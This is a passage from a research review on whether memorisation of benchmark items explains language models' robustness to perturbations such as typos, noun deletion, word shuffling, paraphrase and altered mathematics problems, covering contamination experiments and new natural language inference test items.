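where D_seen and D_unseen are the drops on the two groups. Exposure shrinks the overall drop when D_seen is smaller than D_unseen, and enlarges it when D_seen is larger. If accuracy on the seen items fell from 95% to 80%, the exposed model would lose exactly 15 points, the same as the unexposed one. A drop on its own therefore cannot diagnose memorisation.

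Retention does not solve the problem. With four answer options, the exposed model retains 74% of its above-chance performance if it still recognises the perturbed items and 47% if it does not, while the unexposed model retains 57%. In the second case the exposed model looks the most fragile because exposure raised its clean score, which made its drop larger. It is still slightly more accurate on the perturbed items than the unexposed model.

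Separating the two cases requires comparing seen items with unseen ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between exposure and robustness, though they describe their contamination checks as partial.

### Larger models store more of their training text

Exposure to test items matters more as models grow, because larger models can reproduce more of their training data. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of model size, and also with the number of copies of a passage and the length of the prompt. The effect of size held when they repeated the analysis on the T5 and OPT families, but the effect of duplicates was less regular.

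Later studies also found that larger models memorise more. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) gave Pythia models 32 tokens of a training passage and compared their continuation with the next 32. Memorisation roughly tripled between the 70-million-parameter model and the 12-billion one. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) ran a similar test on 20 models from six families with public training data, counting a passage as memorised only if the model reproduced all 32 tokens. The memorisation rate rose steadily with size within each family, but differed by up to 100 times between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%.

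Most of the memorised text is unlike a benchmark question. In Pythia, about three quarters of the memorised passages were code or other text with a strict grammar. Free-form text, the kind most relevant to film reviews and inference items, made up only 5.5% of the memorised passages at 1 billion parameters and 8.6% at 12 billion.

More training text, by contrast, lowers the memorisation rate. Chen, Han and Miyao found a lower rate in OLMo 3 than in OLMo 2 at the same sizes, and attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training set of about 6 trillion tokens. Since developers usually train larger models on more text, a larger model hasn't necessarily memorised a given test item better.

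The choice of tokenizer also affects how much a model memorises. Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021), in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, trained Transformers on randomly labelled SNLI pairs, which a model can only learn by memorising them. A one-layer model fitted about 87% of the labels with a vocabulary of 611 word-pieces and over 98% with 18,336. The trend persisted when they held the number of parameters fixed. They tentatively suggest that this happens because a larger vocabulary makes each text shorter in tokens.

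### Does recall survive a change of wording?

Some evidence suggests that recall is fragile. Chen, Han and Miyao added random noise to the vectors in a model's first layer and measured how far its attention patterns differed from those of an undisturbed run. The patterns partly recovered in later layers, but less so for memorised passages. This may not carry over to perturbed test items, because noise in the vectors differs from a typo in the text, and recalling 32 tokens exactly is harder than remembering which of four answers is right.

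Other evidence suggests that models can still recall training data when the input changes a lot. In the same study, Pythia and StarCoder often reproduced a whole memorised continuation from less than half of the original prompt. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which paraphrased test items in the training data raised benchmark scores, even though a search for matching word sequences did not find them. *LogitTrace* (2025) calls this "implicit contamination", a term that also covers translated and restructured items.

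*Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) tested the effect of seeing test items by fine-tuning models on half of a benchmark. Training on five copies of the original items raised average accuracy on that half by 43%. Training on disguised versions of the items raised it less, but still significantly. Accuracy on the other half also rose, by 11% on average with five copies, perhaps because the models learned the benchmark's format and style. Comparing seen and unseen items from the same benchmark can therefore understate the effect of exposure.

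These experiments mostly train on one wording and test on another, so they support the case in which the model still recognises a reworded item. But fine-tuning on a benchmark exposes a model to it much more intensely than pretraining on billions of web pages that include it a few times.

### The perturbation sensitivity hypothesis

According to the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, a model's performance falls abruptly under small changes to memorised text and gradually under changes to text it has learned to handle in general. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-4o, whose ability to complete a Shakespeare poem collapsed after slight perturbation, while its performance on a recent BBC text declined gradually.

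They then tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks that start from a written description, another model produced five paraphrases, ordered by their distance from the original. For tasks that start from code, a program gave more and more variables random names. Each model answered every version three times. If m₀ is the average performance on the original and m₁ to m₅ are the averages on increasingly altered versions, the sensitivity is

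sensitivity = max over j of (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁)

or the largest fall between one version and the next. The researchers treat a high sensitivity as a sign of possible memorisation.

Their clearest case is StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems. Its sensitivity was about 0.8, far higher than that of the other models on APPS or its own on other benchmarks. They say StarCoder's training data included both APPS, which fits the hypothesis, and CodeContest, another of their benchmarks. But StarCoder's sensitivity on CodeContest was much lower, so known exposure does not always go with high sensitivity.

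The benchmarks that researchers most suspected of leaking gave the opposite result. Sensitivity was below 0.1 for every model on CVEFixes, a collection of security patches. On Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair tasks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general patterns from this data. They also consider that a model that has seen many copies of an item might learn to tolerate noise around it. Low sensitivity would then be a sign of heavy memorisation, as it is when a model still recognises an item after perturbation.

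High sensitivity is equally ambiguous, since it can come from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from memorisation. All the models were more sensitive when writing tests for code (median 0.4 to 0.7) than when writing code (0.2 to 0.4). The more likely explanation is that writing tests is harder, rather than that every model memorised the test-writing benchmarks.

The formula can also produce high values by chance. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, whatever the wording, and each answer is marked right or wrong. With six versions and three answers to each, the largest fall between neighbouring versions averages about 0.5. A model that always or never solves the problem scores 0. Djiré and colleagues reduce this effect by making the models' answers less random, but very easy and very hard items probably still get lower scores.

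### Swapping synonyms and paraphrasing questions

Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, measured how familiar the wording of each test item was. They rated every seven-token run in an item from 1 to 10 by how often it occurred in the pretraining text of two OLMo and two Pythia models, then averaged the ratings. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible way to do an everyday task, accuracy differed by up to 20% between items with familiar and unfamiliar wording. The gap was small on most tests of grammar.

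They next replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which were usually rarer in the pretraining text. The models lost between 16% and 27.5% of their accuracy on PIQA and two other tasks. This fits the idea that the models rely on familiar wording, but the swaps may also have made some sentences odd. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged that 95% of a sample of the altered items kept their meaning, but its judgments are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

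Wording can also be familiar to a model that has not memorised the test item. Ruzzetti and colleagues found that standard measures of memorisation, such as whether a model can reproduce a training passage, did not explain performance on these tasks. Their results may therefore reflect the breadth of pretraining text more than exposure to the tests.

Comparing a model's performance on each question and its paraphrase avoids some of these problems. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) explains that newer models are both more capable and more likely to have been trained on a benchmark, so comparing them with older models mixes the two effects. When one model answers both versions of an item, its ability stays the same, so better performance on the original wording suggests that it has seen the item.

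In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) used this approach on school science questions. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored lower on the paraphrases. He attributes the drop to leftover memorisation or brittleness, but the two cannot be separated with this test.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models also often get the original question wrong and a paraphrase right. Memorisation of the original can't explain those cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, 80 answers change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 3 points, but someone who looked only at the 80 might conclude that the model had memorised 8% of the test. If wording alone causes about 50 changes in each direction, memorisation can explain at most about 30 of the 80. Even those could have another cause, such as paraphrases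 that are slightly less clear than the originals.

### Mathematics problems with new numbers

Another way to test for memorisation is to change a known problem so that its old answer becomes wrong. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants than on the originals. They concluded that the models were limited in their logical reasoning, but memorising the original problems would produce the same pattern.

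Recognising a problem can hurt the model when the numbers have been changed, because the stored answer is then usually wrong, whereas a typo leaves it correct. Suppose the model in the invented example gives the old answer to most of the seen items and gets only 10% of them right. Its overall accuracy would be 34.5%, a drop of 36 points, which is larger than if it had not recognised them. A small drop on altered mathematics problems is therefore better evidence against memorisation than a small drop under typos.

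*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. A program changes all or part of one person's statement and accepts the new puzzle only if it has exactly one solution and that solution differs from the original. The program is also designed to keep the difficulty about the same.

This last condition is the hardest to meet, because altered problems may be harder than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic was unlikely to explain their results, because they had kept the numbers close to the original ranges and most final answers had fewer than five digits. Accuracy dropped much more on a longer version of the problems with answers of similar length, so something besides the size of the answers can lower accuracy. This does not rule out arithmetic as the cause of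 the smaller drop on the basic variants.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. They measured the amount of arithmetic in a problem by

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

summed over the whole numbers n written as digits in the text. A problem with the numbers 5, 12 and 100 has γ ≈ 3.8, and one with 8, 45 and 250 has γ ≈ 5.0. They found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed.

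The drop was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The analysis allowed each template to have its own difficulty, because 50 variants of one problem are not independent. Controlling for γ removed the significance for half of those 8 models.

Chance matters so much because there are few originals. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any version of a problem, its score on 100 originals has a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of a few points could easily mean that the model was lucky on the originals. The agreement between 25 models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be a little easier than their variants, every model would tend to do worse on the variants.

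The 12 other models may also have memorised some questions, since a drop that is not significant may still be real. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Długosz and colleagues changed the eight worked examples that precede each question, writing two versions in ordinary language and two that asked for a short computer program. For five of the eight affected models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four prompts. The questions had not changed, so a model that had memorised them should still have done better on them than on their variants. This suggests that much of the drop in those five models came from something other than memorisation, such as difficulty with arithmetic or with the original format.

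The eight affected models all have about 9 billion parameters or fewer and come from several families with different training, so we can't tell from them whether the drop shrinks with size. Three of them, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Phi-3.5-mini, still had a significant drop with at least one of the new prompts, though Phi-3.5-mini only just met the threshold, at p = 0.0495.

Later benchmarks handle difficulty in different ways:

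- *MATH-Perturb* (2025) contrasts simple changes, after which the original method still works, with hard changes, after which it does not. The hard problems deliberately need more advanced skills, so a drop on them mixes memorised methods with lack of skill. Its case studies found that models can reuse a memorised method without repeating any text verbatim.
- *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the numbers in a problem, supplies the original answer, and asks for the hidden number. "Three boxes hold four pens each, how many pens are there?" would become a question about how many pens each box holds if there are twelve in total. A second model checks that the new problem has one solution. Working backwards may still be harder than working forwards.
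- *LPDS* (2026) uses the GSM-Symbolic templates with more possible names and objects but the same number ranges. It varies difficulty while keeping the logic of the problem, so difficulty becomes something the researchers control.

### Inserting test items into pretraining

With all these methods, nobody knows which items a model has seen. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the items to the training text themselves.

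Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair received ordinary web text, and the other received the same text plus inserted passages, including items from five standard benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and PIQA. They first removed existing documents that matched the insertions, then randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times. Random assignment matters because items that are common on the web may also be easier.

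The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, and a model could forget inserted text once it stopped seeing it during training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar pattern for answers from seven benchmarks. Their effect on accuracy grew with the number of repetitions and mostly faded with further training. After that training, the effect was still significant for the items repeated 144 times and for those repeated least, but not for those in between. The researchers attribute this uneven result to differences between the groups of questions.

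A little exposure to test items can have almost no effect on scores. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), including five copies of a test set in pretraining produced no consistent gain. The exposed model scored much higher just after training on the items, but the gap closed with more training. After post-training, the gap was above 2% in all but one comparison, so it can reopen when a model is trained to follow instructions.

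The effect may also depend on model size. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports modest gains from inserting test items into the pretraining data of a 124-million-parameter model. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) compares models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on translation and finds that inserted test sentences inflated BLEU more for the larger model. Even an 8-billion-parameter model may need a lot of exposure to improve its average score much. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a model of that size deliberately trained on test data, which needed benchmark items to make up 16% of the final training mix to match Qwen-2-7B.

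These gains limit how much light exposure to test items can change an accuracy drop. In the invented example, seen items had a 35-point advantage. If the advantage were only 5 points, clean accuracy on seen items would be 65%, and losing the whole advantage under perturbation would make the overall drop 16.5 points instead of 15. Exposure would have to be heavy or recent to explain large differences between models.

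These experiments mostly measure the effect of exposure on clean accuracy. Researchers could also use Hubble to measure its effect under perturbation, because the inserted items have known numbers of copies. They could add the same kinds of typos to items that appeared 256 times in a model's training data and items that never appeared, then compare the drops in accuracy.

### Turning memorisation up during training

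Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, controlled how strongly a model memorises instead of how many copies it reads. They took six models, from DistilGPT2 with 82 million parameters to an OPT model with 27 billion, and five multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark, they put 50 items with their answers into the training text and held out the other 950. They then trained versions of each model that differed only in a number α between 0 and 1, using the loss

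L = (1 − α) · L_std + α · L_mem

L_std is the ordinary loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct next token a low probability. L_mem does the same after multiplying all the model's scores by ten, which exaggerates the differences between them. If the model gives the correct token a score of 0.8 and a wrong one 1.0, the correct token has a probability of about 45% under the ordinary loss but only 12% after the multiplication, so the penalty is much larger. Raising α therefore pushes the model to be confident about the exact tokens in its training text, and the effect is greatest for items that it revisits many times.

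Accuracy on the seen items rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Between α = 0 and α = 1, it rose by an average of about 10 points for DistilGPT2 and 21 points for the largest model, while accuracy on unseen items hardly changed. The method seems to increase memorisation without making the model generally better or worse, although 50 seen items per benchmark is a small sample. For the largest models, Zhang and Emami started from public versions whose training data may already have included the benchmarks.

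They tested robustness on a different benchmark, SWAG, in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations. They compared accuracy on clean and perturbed items for each value of α, averaged over three training runs.

| α | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.5% | 29.2% | 0.3 points |
| 0.4 | 30.8% | 30.7% | 0.2 points |
| 0.8 | 29.7% | 29.5% | 0.2 points |
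| 1 | 30.9% | 29.5% | 1.4 points |

Zhang and Emami call the results inconclusive. Guessing gives 25%, so accuracy could fall by at most about 6 points, which rules out drops as large as the 12, 15 and 24 points in the invented example. The largest drop occurs at the highest α, as it would if recall depended on exact wording, but it is about the size of the variation between training runs. The result is compatible with memorisation making a model more robust, more brittle or neither, so it should not count as evidence that memorisation has no effect.

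It is also unclear whether memorisation rose on SWAG. Zhang and Emami compared perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on unseen and seen items. The gap shrank from 5.7 to 0.6 as α increased, and they interpreted this as stronger memorisation. But a model that had memorised the seen items should predict them much better than the unseen ones, which would widen the gap. In their loss figures for injected items, the gap between unseen and seen items did widen, from 0.17 to 0.82.

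A better test would add typos to both seen and unseen items at each value of α, using the same models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raising α from 0 to 0.6 increased GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on seen items, but only from 63.2% to 64.8% on unseen items. Adding typos would show whether the 10-point gain on seen items persists when the text changes. With only 50 seen items, the standard error of each accuracy would be over 6 points, so the test would need several hundred seen items.

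## How robust are models on test items they cannot have seen?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected inference items that no model could have seen, rather than inserting test items into training text. They deleted or shuffled words in these items, or removed the premise, and compared models' results with those on older public benchmarks. In natural language inference, the wording of the hypothesis is the cue most likely to survive these changes.

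### Hypotheses that give away their labels

To build SNLI and MNLI, people read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI items and 54% of MNLI items correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would get about 35% right.

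The classifier works because the writers had habits. For contradictions, they used negation words and often had someone sleeping, which rules out most other activities. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog". For neutral items, they added a detail or purpose that the premise does not mention. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of a neutral hypothesis has puppies running "to catch a stick". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis in its data containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. Most of these words are rare, so a classifier needs many of them. The problem is not limited to SNLI and MNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), a model that saw only hypotheses clearly did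 better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

Gururangan and colleagues called an item easy if their classifier got it right and hard if it did not. ESIM, the recurrent model that TextFooler attacked, scored 86.2% on easy MNLI items and 59.3% on hard ones. Pretrained models seem to depend less on shortcuts in the hypothesis. DIIN, the most accurate of the three older models that Gururangan and colleagues tested, scored 86.5% on all SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that RoBERTa scored 92.6% and 84.7% on the same sets, although RoBERTa had trained on more data. These shortcuts therefore can't explain the whole advantage of pretrained models on clean text.

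Nie and colleagues built ANLI to contain fewer such cues. Writers saw a passage and a target label, then tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Other people checked the labels, and the test sets include only items that fooled the model and had their labels confirmed. A hypothesis with a cue the model had already learned would rarely fool it. The model was BERT-large in the first of three rounds and a group of RoBERTa models in the other two, where the models had also been trained on items from earlier rounds.

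ANLI's hypotheses still contain some cues to the label. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, where guessing gets 33%. RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% when it also saw the premises, so the premises added less than 3 points in rounds 2 and 3.

### Fine-tuned models without nouns or word order

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and deleted one class of words at a time from the test items. Without nouns, the model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 69.8%, so it kept 72% of its above-chance performance. For example, it still correctly labelled the hypothesis "The discourages to consult with any" as a contradiction.

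Deleting adverbs lowered BERT's accuracy by 11.3 points, almost as much as deleting nouns did (13.9 points), although the test set has more than four times as many nouns as adverbs. Taggers usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs, which may be part of the reason. When Talman and colleagues also deleted the nouns from the training items, BERT's accuracy on test items without nouns rose to 73.4%, presumably because it had learned to make more use of the remaining words.

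Removing nouns from ANLI lowered a RoBERTa-large model's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7% in round 1, from 48.9% to 36.0% in round 2, and from 44.4% to 32.4% in round 3, where it was slightly worse than guessing. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy to between 34% and 36% in every round. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI is a better test of understanding than MNLI.

In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, the same group (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. Deleting nouns lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy on sentiment from 94.6% to 87.3%, and its score on judging whether a sentence is grammatical (a correlation, multiplied by 100) from 64.1 to 17.8.

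For some tasks, the words left after the nouns are removed are a legitimate basis for the answer. A list of emotional terms gave the right sentiment for 383 of the 761 noun-less sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly. In a paraphrase task, 76% of the noun-less pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly still had a word in one sentence and its paraphrase in the other. RoBERTa also guessed a hidden noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too.

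Neither study included a recurrent model, but Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) did in *UnNatural Language Inference*. They trained RoBERTa-large, a bidirectional LSTM and several other models on MNLI, then shuffled each test pair in 100 different ways so that no word kept its place. For items each model had originally labelled correctly, RoBERTa labelled 71% of the shuffled versions correctly and the LSTM 80%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, accuracy across all items fell from 91% to about 67% for RoBERTa and from 66% to between 62% and 65% for the LSTM. RoBERTa therefore kept about 60% of its above-chance performance and the LSTM about 90%.

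By this test, the LSTM loses less accuracy than the large pretrained model. This suggests that the LSTM's answers barely depended on word order, so its smaller loss is hardly a strength. Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, and got 58% and 38% right.

A model can also learn to treat scrambled text as meaningless without losing accuracy on ordinary text. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about a shuffled copy of each training pair. Before this training, 98% of MNLI items had at least one shuffled version that RoBERTa labelled correctly. Afterwards only 33% did, the share expected if it gave every shuffled pair the same label. Its accuracy on unshuffled pairs stayed at about 91%.

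### Eight language models that work from a prompt

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the deletion and shuffling tests on eight newer models without training them on the task, using prompts that asked for a one-word answer. They first reran the older experiments and matched the published MNLI scores to within 0.6 points. The table shows clean accuracy and the retention after deleting all nouns. It includes a fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison, and the ANLI figures are averages over that dataset's three rounds.

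| System | MNLI, clean | MNLI, retention | ANLI, clean | ANLI, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
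| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Both a fine-tuned RoBERTa and a prompted model with hundreds of times as many parameters keep more on MNLI than on ANLI, so the difference seems to come mainly from the benchmarks. Retention is also mostly low, at 17% to 48% for the prompted models, on RTE, a smaller inference set where a simple classifier can't predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

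Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, keeps almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis overstate the contrast when they write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, since Mistral keeps 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI. Grok's results come from only 400 items per task, and they use raw accuracy because the provider returns no answer scores. Grok may have worked out some of the missing nouns from the context, but one model can't show whether reasoning has this effect in general.

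The two OLMo 3 models provide the best evidence on the effect of size because they trained on the same data. The larger one is 10 points more accurate on clean ANLI, but the two keep nearly the same share on MNLI without nouns, 68% and 70%. After shuffling, both keep 52%. When the premise is missing, the larger model keeps 39% and the smaller one 32%, so the larger model may be slightly better at using clues in the hypothesis. These are only two models, less than five times apart in size, so they provide little evidence about models a thousand times larger than an LSTM.

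The contrast between MNLI and ANLI is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it looks, because ANLI also has much longer premises and items that its writers deliberately made hard. Many of its labels also depend on details that deletion removes. Nie and colleagues classed 38% of a sample from round 1 as involving numbers or quantities. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all numbers, the open models kept 96% to 98% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI.

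ANLI's hypotheses also reveal more of the answer than the noun test suggests. Without the premise, GPT-4o keeps 37% on ANLI and 26% on MNLI, and Muse Glimmer keeps 32% and 17%. ANLI's cues may be more often in nouns, or a model may already know whether a statement about a famous person is true. Deleting nouns would remove such clues but leave MNLI's "not" and "never" in place.

### Had the models seen the test items?

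MNLI is older than ANLI and widely copied, so memorisation could produce the same contrast. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of exposure in three ways.

The researchers hid one content word in each item and prompted Qwen3.8 to fill it in, reasoning that a model that had memorised the item would recover the word. In sentence-pair tasks, the model supplied the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, but often because the same word appeared in the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%. The rate for MNLI was unexceptional at 29%, and the rate for ANLI was about the same.

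They also measured the probability a model assigned to the least likely tokens in each item, which should be higher if the model has trained on the text. For the larger OLMo 3 model, the items with the highest probabilities on this measure came from rounds 1 and 2 of ANLI. Qwen3.8 showed no such pattern.

The most direct check was a search of OLMo's public pretraining text for exact 13-word sequences from the test items. It found matches for 72% of the premises in round 1 of ANLI and 71% in round 2, compared with 21% in MNLI. This fits the surprise scores, because those ANLI rounds use Wikipedia passages. Models have therefore probably read more of ANLI's source text than of MNLI's, yet they keep less of their accuracy on ANLI.

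A copy of the hypothesis would be better evidence that the benchmark had leaked, but the search found only 18 of the 448 MNLI hypotheses with at least 13 words. It could not count shorter hypotheses, which make up more than three quarters of the MNLI sample, and it would also miss reformatted copies. It covered OLMo 2's training text because there was not yet a searchable index for OLMo 3.

The researchers then checked whether accuracy fell less on items whose premise the search had found. They tested four open models on four datasets (MNLI and the three ANLI rounds) under five perturbations, for a total of 80 comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 7 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 4. Some of those 7 differences were positive and others negative. The average difference across all 80 was −0.8 points.

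This is reasonable evidence against a large effect of exposure to source text, at least for the two OLMo models. For Qwen3.8 and Muse Glimmer, OLMo's training text is only a stand-in, because nobody outside the companies knows what those models were trained on. Individual comparisons could also miss differences of several points, because some groups are small. In round 1 of ANLI, for example, the search found all but about 280 premises. Too few hypotheses appeared in the pretraining text to make the same comparison for them.

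### Items that need no premise

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then tested the shortcut explanation with a classifier given only the hypotheses. Like Gururangan and colleagues, they split the items into easy ones, which the classifier got right, and hard ones. If the shortcut explanation is correct, models should lose less accuracy on the easy items while the cues remain.

The two OLMo models and Qwen3.8 lost less accuracy on easy items than on hard ones. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the gap was 7.5 points when the nouns were missing, 10.2 after shuffling, and 18.1 without the premise. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps were 4.0, 6.7 and 17.0 points. Qwen3.8's gap without nouns was only 2.0 points.

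The gap reverses when only nouns and verbs are kept, which removes function words, including "not" and "no". All three models then lose 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items.

The classifier gets 54.3% of MNLI items right, but some of these count as easy only because it guessed correctly. Suppose cues give it the right answer on a share k of items and it picks one of the three labels at random on the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.543, so k is about 31%, and roughly two in five of the easy items are lucky guesses. The true effect of cues is therefore probably larger than these gaps suggest.

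The other models fit this account much less well. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek showed a reliable gap in the expected direction only when the premise was missing, and Mistral and Grok showed none. The researchers tested these models on at most 2,000 MNLI items, so small gaps would be hard to detect, but GPT-4o's reversal is not small. They don't explain it, and they say they can't rule out that these models memorised MNLI.

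### The 368 new items

The new items are a stronger test because no model can have stored them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles and news pages written after 1 September 2026, and excluded any sentence that shared a run of 13 words with OLMo's pretraining text. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses from two prompts. The MNLI-style prompt used MNLI's original instructions and examples from its training set, while the cue-free prompt prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

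Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels. The researchers kept an item only if every label matched the intended one and nobody flagged a problem. That left 168 MNLI-style items, 148 cue-free ones, and 52 pairs made from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia article. The hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MNLI, scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, so the two styles differ in cues.

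The models scored 93% to 100% on the unperturbed items. The table shows how much of their above-chance performance they kept under two kinds of perturbation.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
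| Muse Glimmer | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

When nouns are removed, all eight models retain more accuracy on the MNLI-style items. Each also retains 4 to 16 points more on these new items than on MNLI, where memorised items could have helped it. If memorisation were the main reason for high retention on MNLI, retention should be clearly lower on the new items. However, the new items are easier and have more cues than MNLI's, which could hide a modest effect of exposure.

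The split into easy and hard items also predicts accuracy loss more consistently here than on MNLI. Within the MNLI-style set, each model lost 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, and seven of the eight gaps were statistically reliable. GPT-4o and the other hosted models showed this pattern here but not on MNLI.

With so few items, the standard error of a gap between the two styles is roughly 8 points. The gaps for Qwen3.8 and the OLMo models (18 to 25 points) are unlikely to be due to chance, but DeepSeek's 4 points could easily be. The agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same items.

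Another possible explanation for the reversal when only nouns and verbs remain is that deleting the other words changes the correct label. Without "not", "the kid is not running" means the opposite, so even a perfect reader would give an answer that is marked wrong. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. If a third of the 168 items are contradictions, about 22 of them contain a negation. Getting all 22 wrong would lower retention by about 20 points, which is within the 12 to 26 point range of the observed reversals. The function words therefore affect the models' answers, but this result can't show whether the models use them as a shortcut or read them for their meaning.

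The language models that wrote the hypotheses may also have left cues in them. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's writers had received. A BERT that saw only the resulting hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict what the people in the premise were doing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ruled out the known human habits, but a classifier trained on MNLI may not detect habits peculiar to Llama or GPT-5.5. Cues of this kind could be why models still score 37% to 57% on the supposedly cue-free items when the nouns are removed.

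The human check was also limited. Most items have only one label, the volunteers who did the labelling were all non-native English speakers, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. On the 32 items with several labels, agreement was good (Krippendorff's α = 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Testing on new items rules out stored answers, but not every effect of exposure to a benchmark. A model that read MNLI's labelled training set during pretraining could have learned to associate negation with contradiction, and that association would also help it on newly written items. Fine-tuned models learn such cues in the same way. Some of the robustness that comes from shortcuts could then be a result of exposure to the benchmark, even if the model has memorised no test items.

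### Answers from biomedical knowledge

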